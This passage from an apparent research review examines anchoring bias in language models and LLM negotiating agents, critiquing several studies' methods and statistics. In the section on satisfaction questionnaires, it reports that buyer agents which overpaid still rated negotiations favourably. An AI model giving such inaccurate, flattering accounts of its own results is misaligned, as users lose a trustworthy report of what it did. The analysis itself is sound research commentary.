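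Whether an anchor changes a model's answer might depend more on the model's confidence than on its accuracy. Suppose the true answer to a question is 27 days and the anchor is 49. One model assigns 95 per cent probability to 20 days, which is wrong, and 5 per cent to 49. Another assigns 55 per cent to 27 days, which is right, and 45 per cent to 49. If the anchor multiplies the odds in favour of 49 by 2.7 in both models, the first model's probability for 20 falls to about 88 per cent, and it still answers 20. The second model's probability for 27 falls to about 31 per cent, and its most likely answer becomes 49, because it started with only a small preference for 27.

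The same pattern would appear if the models treated every number in the prompt as weak evidence. In the bicycle example, a specialist rightly gives an asking price little weight and a newcomer rightly gives it a lot. If a model applied that rule to a number from a slot machine, its estimate would barely shift when it was confident and would shift a good deal when it was unsure. Its mistake would be treating the number as relevant to the question.

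This evidence alone does not show that the confident model is *resistant*. A resistant model changes its estimates little in response to uninformative numbers but still responds to real information, while a model that is sure of a wrong answer may ignore both. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to present the same number once as irrelevant and once as evidence.

### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

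Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran this test in November 2026 on some of the newest models in the literature. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at low and high reasoning settings), along with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

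The anchoring part used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. For each question, Jhang multiplied the true value by 1.5 to get the high anchor and divided it by 1.5 to get the low one. For a true value of 300, the anchors would be 450 and 200. In one version of the prompt, the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". Each call was separate, with no web search or other tools.

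Jhang computed the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, so that proportional changes count equally for large and small quantities:

index = [ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The index for the reliable source minus the index for the random numbers measures how well a model distinguishes the two.

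Responses to the two labels varied by model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for random numbers. The planned tests found no statistically significant pull from these numbers for Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B, running without its reasoning mode, had an index of about 0.95, so it treated a randomly generated number almost as if it were the answer.

The good results for the newest models are less reassuring than they look. In trial runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini already knew too many of the answers, so Jhang withdrew their anchoring results from the formal tests. A model that knows the right answer can properly ignore both a random number and a "reliable" source that is off by half. Its two indices and the difference between them will all be near zero, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a question it can't answer, such as what a stranger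 will pay for a used camera.

Jhang mainly wanted to test a possible remedy. Averaging several estimates of the same quantity can improve people's accuracy, so Jhang had each model answer in two formats. In one, the model gave a single number. In the other, it gave five estimates, each weighted by how likely it was, and Jhang took the weighted average. The table gives the index for random anchors in the two models with the largest reported changes. The bracketed numbers show what each index would mean for a quantity whose true value is 300, if the estimates spread evenly around it in proportional terms.

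| Model | Single estimate | Weighted average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 (204 and 440) | 0.338 (262 and 344) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 (295 and 305) | 0.197 (277 and 325) |

The five estimates greatly reduced anchoring in the model where it was severe but introduced some in the model that had almost none. In Sonnet, Jhang found no significant difference between the formats. The figures in the table are descriptive averages, not formal test results, but they are enough to rule out a general recommendation.

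A model also writes its five estimates in one reply, each with the previous ones in its context, so an anchored first estimate can influence the rest in a way that is less likely when a person makes five estimates on different days. The request itself can change the answers too. In a follow-up on probability problems, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. When Jhang averaged a single set of answers with and without the weights, the error differed by only about 0.05 points, so almost all of the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from using them in the average.

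The anchoring questions were one of five experiments. The others tested hindsight, base rates, combined probabilities and default options. The models did so well on the base-rate problems in trial runs that Jhang left these out of the formal tests. Of the 45 formal tests in the other four experiments, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about. In that test, after learning how a story ended, gpt-oss-120b gave less accurate probabilities for that ending when it had to provide five estimates.

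### Where the anchor acts inside a model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Attention components carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward components process each word separately. Researchers can record the activations, overwrite some of them and see whether the answer changes.

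The most direct way to do this is *activation patching*. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted version that disrupts the information of interest, so that the answer changes.
3. Run the corrupted version again, but restore one saved activation, belonging to one word in one layer. If the model moves back towards its original answer, that activation carried some of the information.

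Repeating the last step for each word and layer produces a map of where the information matters. Huang and colleagues made such maps for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions on which it had anchored. In the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the final estimate, but no more than the words naming the quantity being estimated. The model's own answer to the comparison had hardly any effect, which suggests that the number shifted the estimate, not the model's answer about it. All these effects appeared in the first half of the model's 32 layers.

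Huang and colleagues infer that anchoring is shallow, and that reasoning may help by diluting the anchor with other information. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it didn't anchor. But a model may mention the anchor because it is already anchored, or because the question gives it little else to write about, so this correlation doesn't establish that mentioning the anchor less reduces anchoring.

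Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections between components through which the slot-machine number reaches the answer, a task known as *circuit localisation*. Patching every connection separately would take far too many runs, so they used an approximation:

1. Run each anchored prompt and its control, and record how every connection differs between them.
2. Compute how far the model prefers the correct option to the anchor's option. For every model, a slot-machine number reduced this preference on average.
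3. Estimate each connection's share of the reduction by multiplying how much the connection changed by how sensitive the preference is to it.
4. Keep only the highest-ranked connections as they were in the control run, give everything else its anchored values, and check how much of the original preference returns.

Suppose the preference is 5 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run. If keeping the best connections brings it to 4.2, they recover (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 80 per cent, of the difference. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method recovered 92 to 97 per cent. Methods that ranked whole components recovered 36 to 71 per cent. The effect seems to lie in particular routes between components, so an engineer probably couldn't remove it by switching off a few "biased" components.

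Low and high anchors affected the models' estimates through mostly the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections were common to both, and a circuit found with low anchors worked nearly as well for high ones. In Llama the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, in line with what Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers. The concentration in early layers may therefore be specific to Llama rather than a general feature of anchoring.

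Instruction training also changed which connections mattered most for anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues kept only the top 5 per cent of connections in the base Qwen2.5-7B, they recovered 92 per cent of the low-anchor effect using the model's own ranking, but only 29 per cent using the ranking from its instruction-trained version. A repair made by editing these connections would therefore need to be checked again after any further training. The method depends on multiple-choice questions in which the anchor is one of the options, so it may miss part of what happens when a model writes its own number.

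### Is the bias unavoidable?

If information from the anchor always reaches the answer, perhaps no amount of training can prevent anchoring. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to have proved this for autoregressive models, which write text one piece at a time and cover nearly all the chatbots in use. They make three assumptions:

- Attention weights are never negative, and at least one earlier position receives some attention from a later one.
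- Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction known as causal masking.
- The output depends on both the content and the order of the input.

They then consider an anchor *a* that comes before a question *q*. At each layer, the question's position gives the anchor some attention weight *A*, and takes in that much of a set of numbers *V* that represents the anchor. From this they derive a lower bound on how much information the model's estimate *ŷ* contains about the anchor:

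I(*ŷ*; *a* | *q*) ≥ Σ E[*A*] · H(*V*) > 0

The sum runs over the layers, and H measures how much information *V* can carry. With typical values of 32 layers, an average weight of 0.05 and 2 units of information (nats) per layer, they calculate a minimum of 3.2 nats.

Wu and colleagues describe the 3.2 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even that order of magnitude is impossible in an ordinary anchoring experiment. If the anchor is equally likely to be high or low, it carries only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, and the answer can't contain more information about the anchor than that. The bound is too large because it adds up the layers as though each supplied new information about the anchor, when they all carry the same number.

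The proof also fails at an earlier step. It shows at most that information about the anchor reaches the place where the model computes its answer, and later layers can still cancel it. For example, one layer could add a tenth of the anchor to the estimate and the next could subtract the same amount. Both layers would attend to the anchor with positive weights, but the estimate wouldn't depend on it. The proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on a linear approximation and leaves out contributions that offset each other. Real models may not cancel anchors so exactly, but it would take experiments to find out.

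Even a sound proof of this kind would establish less than the paper's title implies. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as a rise in the estimate when an irrelevant anchor rises. Their bound concerns any dependence on the anchor, including a shift away from it or a shift in the tenth decimal place, which would be too small to matter in a negotiation.

Removing bias exactly by averaging over every order of the input takes a number of runs that grows factorially, according to a further theorem, so ten items would need 3,628,800 runs. This matters for order effects, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, but has little bearing on an irrelevant number, which stays in the prompt in every order. Causal masking in fact offers a simple safeguard against anchoring, because an estimate that a model writes before the anchor appears can't depend on it.

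*Bias by Necessity* reports experiments on twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3-70B. Wu and colleagues call them frontier models, but all were several generations old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The reported anchoring rates run from 38 to 51 per cent, and the effect was weaker when the anchor came later in an eight-sentence text. Anchoring was common in those models, but the results don't show that it was unavoidable. Gpt-oss-120b's index of 0.04 in Jhang's experiment suggests that the effect can be very small in a model of the same basic type.

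Wu and colleagues also used the theory to predict how much position matters in people. They predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and report observing 0.52. However, the group averages they give, 0.51 and 0.68 with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, imply an effect of about 0.79, which is above the predicted range.

### A limit written in the prompt

In all these experiments, except in the last stages of some remedies, the model had to estimate a number it had not been given. An agent whose prompt reads "do not pay more than $550" already has the number. If confidence protects a model against anchors, a stated limit should be hard to shift, because the model has nothing to estimate. None of these studies tested that directly or reported how often an irrelevant number would shift a stated limit.

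The closest evidence comes from a proofreading test in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026). Six models were given 123 short passages and told that each contained a specific number of errors. The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. When it rose by four, from the low figure to the high one, the number of errors reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 82 to 94 per cent of that amount. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one genuine error when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and five that did not exist.

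Two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview, moved by only about 5 and 4 per cent. They also reported too few errors under every prompt, so this may reflect a general tendency to under-report errors rather than resistance to the number. Yang doesn't claim that the other four were anchored, either. They may have read "exactly six errors" in the prompt as an instruction and followed it.

This readiness to follow stated numbers should help a negotiating agent stay within its principal's limit, but it could also pull the agent's offers towards that limit, as when the Gemini agents of Deng and colleagues treated a maximum price as a target. The other side's figures also reach the model as text, and Yang's experiment doesn't show whether a model would give "this bicycle is worth $700" less weight when a seller says it than when its principal does.

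Even with a stated limit, the agent has to estimate the lowest price the other side will accept. When Carla changed her estimate of that price in the earlier example, her best offer rose by $50 although her limit stayed the same. If an irrelevant number caused the same change in a model bargaining for her, it could cost her $50 without the model coming near her limit.

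## How far opening offers move counteroffers and final prices

Most researchers who study opening offers by language models let the models choose their own offers and then check whether higher openings go with higher final prices. They usually do, and some of the correlations are above 0.9. A few researchers have instead changed the opening themselves or instructed a model to open high. Their experiments give better evidence that the opening causes the difference in price, though they have problems too.

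### First and final prices in NegotiationArena

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a program in which language models play bargaining games against each other. In the price game, only the seller is told what the object cost to make, and only the buyer is told the most it is willing to pay. The seller always makes the first offer. To look for anchoring, Bianchi and colleagues ran 100 games between two copies of a GPT-4 version from November 2023, with costs from 20 to 40 and buyers' limits from 60 to 80.

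The rank correlation between the first price and the final price was 0.716. A rank correlation compares orderings, so a value of 1 would mean that ranking the games by opening price and by final price gives the same order. It doesn't measure how much the final price changes with the opening price. If every extra 10 on the opening added just 1 to the final price, the rank correlation would still be 1.

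Bianchi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of strong anchoring, but the seller's cost could also explain it. As with people who choose their own openings, a seller with a high cost may both open high and hold out for more. Suppose every seller opens at 20 above cost and every game ends at 10 above cost. A seller with a cost of 20 opens at 40 and sells at 30, and one with a cost of 40 opens at 60 and sells at 50. Opening offers and final prices are then perfectly correlated, but the opening need not have influenced the buyer, because the cost determines both.

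Each new offer was also close to the average of the two before it, but this only weakly suggests that GPT-4 splits the difference. In almost any price negotiation, the next offer lies between the last two, so it will correlate with their average even if nobody aims for the middle. A spike at the exact midpoint, which Keniston and colleagues found in human bargaining, would be stronger evidence.

Buyers made a clearer mistake in a variation on the game where Bianchi and colleagues gave them a limit roughly ten times the seller's cost, so that almost any asking price would be a bargain. Such a buyer should accept the asking price or offer less, but in 41 per cent of 100 games it offered more, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. Prompting the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treats meeting in the middle as necessary for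 a negotiation to succeed. If a buyer with a limit of 400 looks for a middle between that limit and an asking price of 60, it will offer well above the asking price. In that case, the buyer's own limit raises its counteroffer, and the seller's low opening price is a better guide to what it should pay.

Opening first did not guarantee the seller a good price. In the standard version of the game, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60. GPT-4 buyers paid an average of only 41 across the models that played the seller, which gave them 19 of the 20 units between cost and limit, even though the seller always made the first offer. This was partly because GPT-3.5 misunderstood the game. In about a fifth of its price games, it took its production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get.

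### Newer models and a problem with rescaling

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the 100-game experiment at the end of 2025 with two much stronger models, again in self-play. The rank correlation was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. As the temperature increased from 0 to 1.0, Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.90, while Gemini's hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.92. Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not eliminated anchoring in models.

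It is tempting to put these figures next to the correlation of 0.62 between first offers and agreements in Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis and conclude that models anchor more than people. However, Ríos and colleagues did not correlate the prices themselves. They first converted each price into a share of the bargaining range:

rescaled price = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

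A rescaled price of 0 means the buyer gets the whole gain, and 1 means the seller does. Rescaling makes sense for comparing games with different ranges, but it can by itself make first and final prices correlate, because the formula uses the same cost and limit for both prices in a game.

A simple calculation made for this report shows how. Suppose the seller opens at 50 in every game and every game ends at 48. Neither price changes from game to game, so the opening can't explain anything about the final price. The table shows what happens after rescaling.

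| Seller's cost | Buyer's limit | Opening of 50, rescaled | Final price of 48, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The rescaled opening offer rises and falls with the rescaled final price. Over the full ranges of costs and limits in the experiment, the two would correlate at about 0.99.

This can happen even if the final prices vary. Suppose the seller still opens at 50 every time and a random-number generator picks the final price from anywhere between 40 and 50, so the opening has no influence on it. The rescaled figures would still correlate at nearly 0.8, about what Ríos and colleagues report for Claude.

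The models behaved much as in the example. Ríos and colleagues found that sellers' opening offers bunched heavily at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever their costs. They call this *semantic anchoring*, although the sellers weren't anchoring on a number that the other side named. It is more like a preference for round prices. Not every opening offer was 50, so some of the correlation may be real, and the unscaled prices would help to show how much. The temperature checks don't help to show this, because the same rescaling affects the results at every temperature.

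Because openings bunch around 50, the buyer can also learn little from them about whether the seller's cost is 20 or 40, and so has little reason to adjust to them. And 50 is the midpoint of the average bargaining range in these games, which runs from 30 to 70. Ríos and colleagues report that final prices were close to openings, but a buyer who accepts an opening in the middle of the range gets about half the gain. These games therefore contain few of the aggressive openings that a principal would worry about.

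A fixed idea of a good opening can hurt the seller. In another set of self-play games, Ríos and colleagues widened the bargaining range from 10 to 90. Sellers gained more than buyers in narrow ranges, but buyers gained more once the range passed about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues suggest that the models placed different subjective values on the object. A simpler possibility is that sellers could not see the buyer's limit, so they could not know when to ask for more.

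### Openings that reveal what the buyer needs

An opening offer can also predict the result because it contains useful information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier and a retailer negotiated a contract that set how many units the retailer would buy and the total payment. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The retailer knew whether demand for the product would average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knew only that the two were equally likely. The retailer made the first offer in some negotiations and the supplier in others, and they had up to ten rounds to agree.

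When the retailer opened, the correlation between the first quantity and the agreed quantity was 0.911, as high as any in the anchoring literature. Sensible bargaining would produce such a correlation in this game. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60, so an extra unit is worth making if its chance of selling is better than one half. The two sides therefore earn the most together when the quantity equals average demand, which is 80 for one type of retailer and 40 for the other. Each type will tend to open and settle near its own average.

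The correlation could be this high even if the opening had no effect. If the first quantity and the agreed quantity varied independently around the right figure, each with a standard deviation of 6 units, their correlation across the two types of retailer would still be about 0.92. A supplier that ignored the opening quantity to avoid being anchored would lose money, since both sides gain from producing the right amount.

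The opening seems to have mattered much less for the payment, where the two sides' interests conflict. Liang and Xu estimated how much each factor in their design contributed to differences in how the parties divided the profit. The patience parameters, which specified in the prompt how fast each side's profit would shrink with every extra round, explained 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced. The model's capability, the type of retailer and which side proposed first together explained the other 10 per cent. This suggests that going first gave little advantage by itself. It doesn't rule out an effect of extreme payment demands, because the estimate concerns who opened, not how ambitious the opening was.

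### One price among ten terms

The correlations so far could come from facts about the negotiators that influence both the opening offer and the final terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce partly checked for this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). They had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, car model, interior and warranty. For every negotiation, they gave each agent random weights for how much it valued each term.

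If the buyer cares a lot about price and little about the interior, and the seller has the opposite priorities, good negotiators should trade a lower price for the seller's choice of interior. Across many negotiations, the final price should therefore depend on how much each side cares about price. In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the final price and either side's weight on price. The first price that anyone proposed predicted the final price much better.

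When the seller gave up its preferred model or interior, it did not get more money in return. The final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price in negotiations where the buyer gave way. The agents seem to have settled the price largely separately from the other terms, by adjusting from the first figure.

The researchers assigned the weights at random and checked them directly, which largely rules out the explanation that sellers who cared more about price both opened and ended higher. But the way the experiment handled offers may account for some of the link between opening and final prices. An agent only had to list the terms it wanted to change, and the software filled in the rest from the previous offer. If the seller opened at $38,000 and the two sides then argued about the warranty, the price stayed at $38,000 unless one of them brought it up again. The opening price could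 therefore carry through to the final one without affecting either agent's judgement. A buyer who never questions the opening price has still lost money, but a reminder to discuss every term might help it more than a warning about anchoring.

The prompts also included an example offer of about $35,000 for a truck, to show the agents how to write an offer. The example was the same in every negotiation, so it can't explain why some final prices were higher than others, though it may have affected where the agents started. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their main experiments with DeepSeek-R1 but report the comparison of prices and weights only for Qwen.

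### Lowering the asking price by $30

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by setting the opening offer themselves. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind within AgoraBench, a larger set of bargaining tests. Three Google models, all now several generations old, tried to buy a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. The fourth column of the table shows the difference in average price between the first two versions, divided by the $30 difference between their openings.

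| Buyer | Average price after $550 | Average price after $520 | Rise in price per extra dollar asked | Average price when the buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $0.42 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $0.49 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $0.18 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid more when the ask was higher. Their prices rose by between a fifth and a half of the increase in the ask, roughly in line with the results from people in the truck negotiation and the Tucson house valuations.

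Oh and colleagues also conclude that a buyer does better by making the first offer. This was true for two of the three models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $485.60 when it opened, more than it paid after either of the seller's openings. A buyer that opens too generously loses the advantage of going first, as sometimes happens with people.

The exact figures don't deserve much weight. Oh and colleagues give no margins of error with these averages, so the $5.40 difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash could easily be due to chance. The averages also cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. In the benchmark's main test of the same kind of market, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal 72 per cent of the time and Flash 62 per cent. If a higher ask prevents deals with the buyers who would have bargained hardest, the average price of the remaining deals will rise even though no buyer pays more.

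It is also unclear whose behaviour changed. The seller is a language model too, and after starting higher it may make smaller concessions, or take longer to come down, like the seller in the bicycle example. The rise in price is a first-offer effect, but the buyer's anchoring may explain only part of it, or none.

A model buyer can also lower its offer partway through a negotiation. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then to $450, and finally went back to $480 and closed the deal. Human buyers normally raise their offers as a negotiation goes on. A buyer that withdraws a better offer and then restores it gives the seller good reason not to take its offers seriously.

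### Telling the seller to open high

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on openings. It used 161 items from a collection of Craigslist listings, each with a description, a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. The seller's prompt included its target price and an instruction to bargain for a higher one. The buyer's prompt included the price it would like to pay and a note that it could accept more "if the item is really good or there are other perks".

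Takenami and colleagues then compared three conditions. In the ordinary condition, neither side had any further instructions. In the second, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and told the seller to use it by opening above its target price, but left the exact figure to the model. In the third, the seller had the same instruction, and the buyer's prompt warned of this tactic and suggested that the buyer concentrate on its own target, make a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price. Each condition had 322 negotiations, two for every item, with a limit of 20 turns per negotiation.

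To compare a stool with an apartment, Takenami and colleagues converted each final price *p* into a utility for each side. If *S* and *B* are the seller's and the buyer's target prices, *s* is the lowest price the seller should accept and *b* is the highest the buyer should pay, then

seller's utility = (*p* − *s*) / (*S* − *s*)

buyer's utility = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *B*)

A party has a utility of 1 if it gets its target price and 0 if it gets its worst acceptable price. The listings contained no worst acceptable prices, so the researchers set the seller's minimum 30 per cent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target, and the buyer's maximum 70 per cent of the way.

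For one item, an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. The formula sets the seller's minimum at $1,836 and the buyer's maximum at $2,244. At a price of $2,150, the buyer's utility is (2,244 − 2,150) / (2,244 − 1,530), or about 0.13. At $2,450 it is about −0.29. A drop of 0.1 in the buyer's utility always corresponds to a price increase of 7 per cent of the distance between the two targets, or about $71 for the apartment.

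To make the average utilities easier to interpret, the table shows them as positions between the buyer's and seller's target prices. A position of 0 per cent means the buyer got its target price, and 100 per cent means the seller did. The same model played both sides in each row.

| Model | Ordinary negotiation | Seller instructed to open high | Seller instructed, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
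| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

In all four models, the instruction to open high moved the average price most of the way to the seller's target or almost exactly to it. The warning helped the buyer, but the buyer still did much worse than in an ordinary negotiation. All the differences between conditions were statistically significant in every model. For a typical apartment, the 26-point increase for GPT-4o would be worth about $265 to the seller, and the 44-point increase for Llama about $450.

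Results vary widely around the averages, partly because of the utility scale. For one stool, the buyer's target was $13 and the seller's was $15. A $1 change in its price changes the utility by 0.71, about as much as a $510 change in the price of the apartment. Cheap items with close targets can therefore strongly influence the results.

The agents never saw the invented limits. GPT-4o buyers went slightly above their supposed maximum on average, even in the ordinary condition, but they broke no instruction because they had only a price they would like to pay and permission to pay more. Takenami and colleagues gave that permission to reduce impasses, which also made it easier for an ambitious seller to succeed. An agent with a firm limit in its prompt might respond quite differently to the same opening.

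The price was also only part of the deal. In one apartment negotiation, a seller with the anchoring instruction offered to look into including some utilities and more flexible lease terms, and the GPT-4o buyer mentioned these when it agreed to $2,450. The prompt explicitly allowed the buyer to pay more for such perks, but the utility formula doesn't count them.

### What the instruction changed

The apartment negotiations show why the instruction's effect may not come from the opening offer. The table lists the offers from two of these negotiations, which both had GPT-4o on each side and used the same target prices and personalities.

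| Step | Ordinary negotiation | Seller instructed to open high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer's first counteroffer | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second offer | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second counteroffer | $1,900 | $1,900 (as a range, $1,800 to $2,000) |
| Seller's third offer, which the buyer accepts | $2,150 | $2,450 |

With the instruction, the seller opened $200 higher, and the buyer accepted a final price $300 higher. If they had met in the middle, the final price would have risen by less than $200. The buyer made the same two counteroffers in both cases, so the higher opening did not visibly change what it was willing to propose. But after the first counteroffer, the seller lowered its price by only $100 with the instruction, compared with $250 without it.

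This is one pair of negotiations and may not be typical. But the instruction told the seller to exploit a bias "to gain an advantage in the negotiation", and a model could well take that as a request to bargain harder throughout. Takenami and colleagues don't report how much higher the openings were on average, so their results can't show how much the price rose for each extra dollar asked. To isolate the effect of the opening offer, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping the seller's later concessions the same.

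The accepted price may still reflect a form of anchoring. After offers of $2,750 and $2,650, a buyer may find $2,450 attractive even though it would have rejected that price after an opening of $2,550. An earlier offer similarly influenced whether Korobkin and Guthrie's students accepted a settlement. If models respond the same way, an opening will affect what they accept more than what they propose, and a study of counteroffers alone would miss the effect.

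### Reasoning models as buyers

Takenami and colleagues also replaced some of the buyers with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 bought from GPT-4o in place of another GPT-4o, and QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, bought from Qwen2.5 in place of another Qwen2.5. Because the seller stayed the same, these comparisons isolate the buyer's effect better than those between rows of the earlier table, where the buyer and seller changed together. The table shows each buyer's utility in an ordinary negotiation and how much it lost in the other two conditions.

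| Buyer | Utility in an ordinary negotiation | Loss when the seller opened high | Loss when the buyer was also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The paper's abstract describes reasoning models as less prone to anchoring. QwQ fits that description, since it lost significantly less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. But o1 did significantly better than GPT-4o only with the warning. Without it, o1 lost 0.40 when the seller opened high, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.38.

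Both reasoning models paid less than their counterparts in every condition, including the ordinary one. When the seller opened high, o1 still paid less than GPT-4o because it already paid less in the ordinary condition. The high opening raised the price o1 paid by as much as it raised GPT-4o's, so o1's lower final price is not evidence that it resisted the opening.

The results for warned buyers are also hard to interpret, because the warning contained bargaining advice that would be useful against any seller, and Takenami and colleagues did not test it against sellers who had no instruction to open high. QwQ's loss of 0.00 comes from comparing a buyer with advice, facing a seller told to open high, to a buyer without advice, facing an ordinary seller. The advice may have protected QwQ from the anchor, or it may have offset the anchor's effect by lowering the price about as much as it would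 have in an ordinary negotiation.

The researchers also read 50 negotiations in which the buyer had the warning and the seller opened at the same price against GPT-4o and o1. In 35 of them, o1 got the lower price. When the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment, GPT-4o agreed to $2,400, while o1 held out until the seller accepted $1,950. The $450 difference shows how much the final price depends on the buyer, but not whether o1 ignored the anchor or simply bargained harder.

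### Satisfied buyers and random personalities

After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues gave both agents a questionnaire that psychologists use with human negotiators. Its sixteen questions cover the outcome, the negotiator's own conduct, the process and the relationship with the other side, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers were slightly less satisfied after paying more, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers were a little more satisfied when the seller had opened high. The GPT-4o buyer's average score for the process, for example, rose from 5.30 to 5.42. In 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers read closely, the buyer paid more and reported higher satisfaction.

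Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer sees the seller's concessions as a success. A seller who comes down from $2,750 to $2,450 seems to have given up $300, but the first $200 was there only because of the instruction. People's satisfaction also doesn't always match how much they gained, so the pattern is not unique to models.

The size of these changes means little. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the finished transcripts and asked the questions again, the buyer's average score for its own conduct in ordinary negotiations rose from 5.16 to 5.97, several times the difference that the high opening made. The direction was more stable, since GPT-4o buyers again gave slightly higher scores after high openings. A user therefore can't rely on an agent's own report of how a negotiation went, because an agent that has overpaid may still say it went well.

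The researchers also gave every agent a random personality, using adjectives for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One buyer, for example, was very organized, very timid and very gloomy. They correlated each trait with the utility the buyer lost when the seller opened high. Across six models, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

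These results don't support the idea that agreeable buyers are more susceptible to a high opening offer, but they can't exclude a weak relationship. With 322 pairs of negotiations, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be significant. Each buyer's loss was also calculated from just one ordinary negotiation and one with a high opening, and the wording of both varied a good deal by chance. That noise would make any real connection between personality and susceptibility look weaker than it is.

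## When the opening offer is extreme

Even if buyers pay more when sellers ask for more, at some point a higher ask stops helping the seller, because the buyer no longer takes it seriously or leaves. For example, a seller can't get $40,000 for a $400 camera by asking for $80,000. The point where a higher ask stops helping depends partly on what makes the ask extreme.

### What counts as extreme

An opening offer can be far from the market value, beyond the other side's reservation value, or implausible as a sincere offer. One offer can be all of these at once, but each calls for a different reply.

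Suppose cameras like Ana's usually sell for about $400. If Ana asks $700, her price is far above market value and above Ben's limit of $500. But a collector who would pay up to $900 because the camera once belonged to her father could accept $700 and still gain $200. If a friend has promised Ben a similar camera for $350, even an ask of $400 is above his limit.

An offer is unlikely to be sincere if the person making it can't have expected to get anything close to it. If Ana asks $5,000 for her camera knowing that it would sell for far less, she doesn't mean it, but she may mean it if she has mistaken the camera for a rare model. Ben has to guess which is true because he can't see what she believes.

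When Ana's asking price is far from the market value, Ben should give it less weight and ask for her reasons. She may have a receipt for an expensive lens, and he would learn more from that than from her price. If she has no reason, he should give her price little weight.

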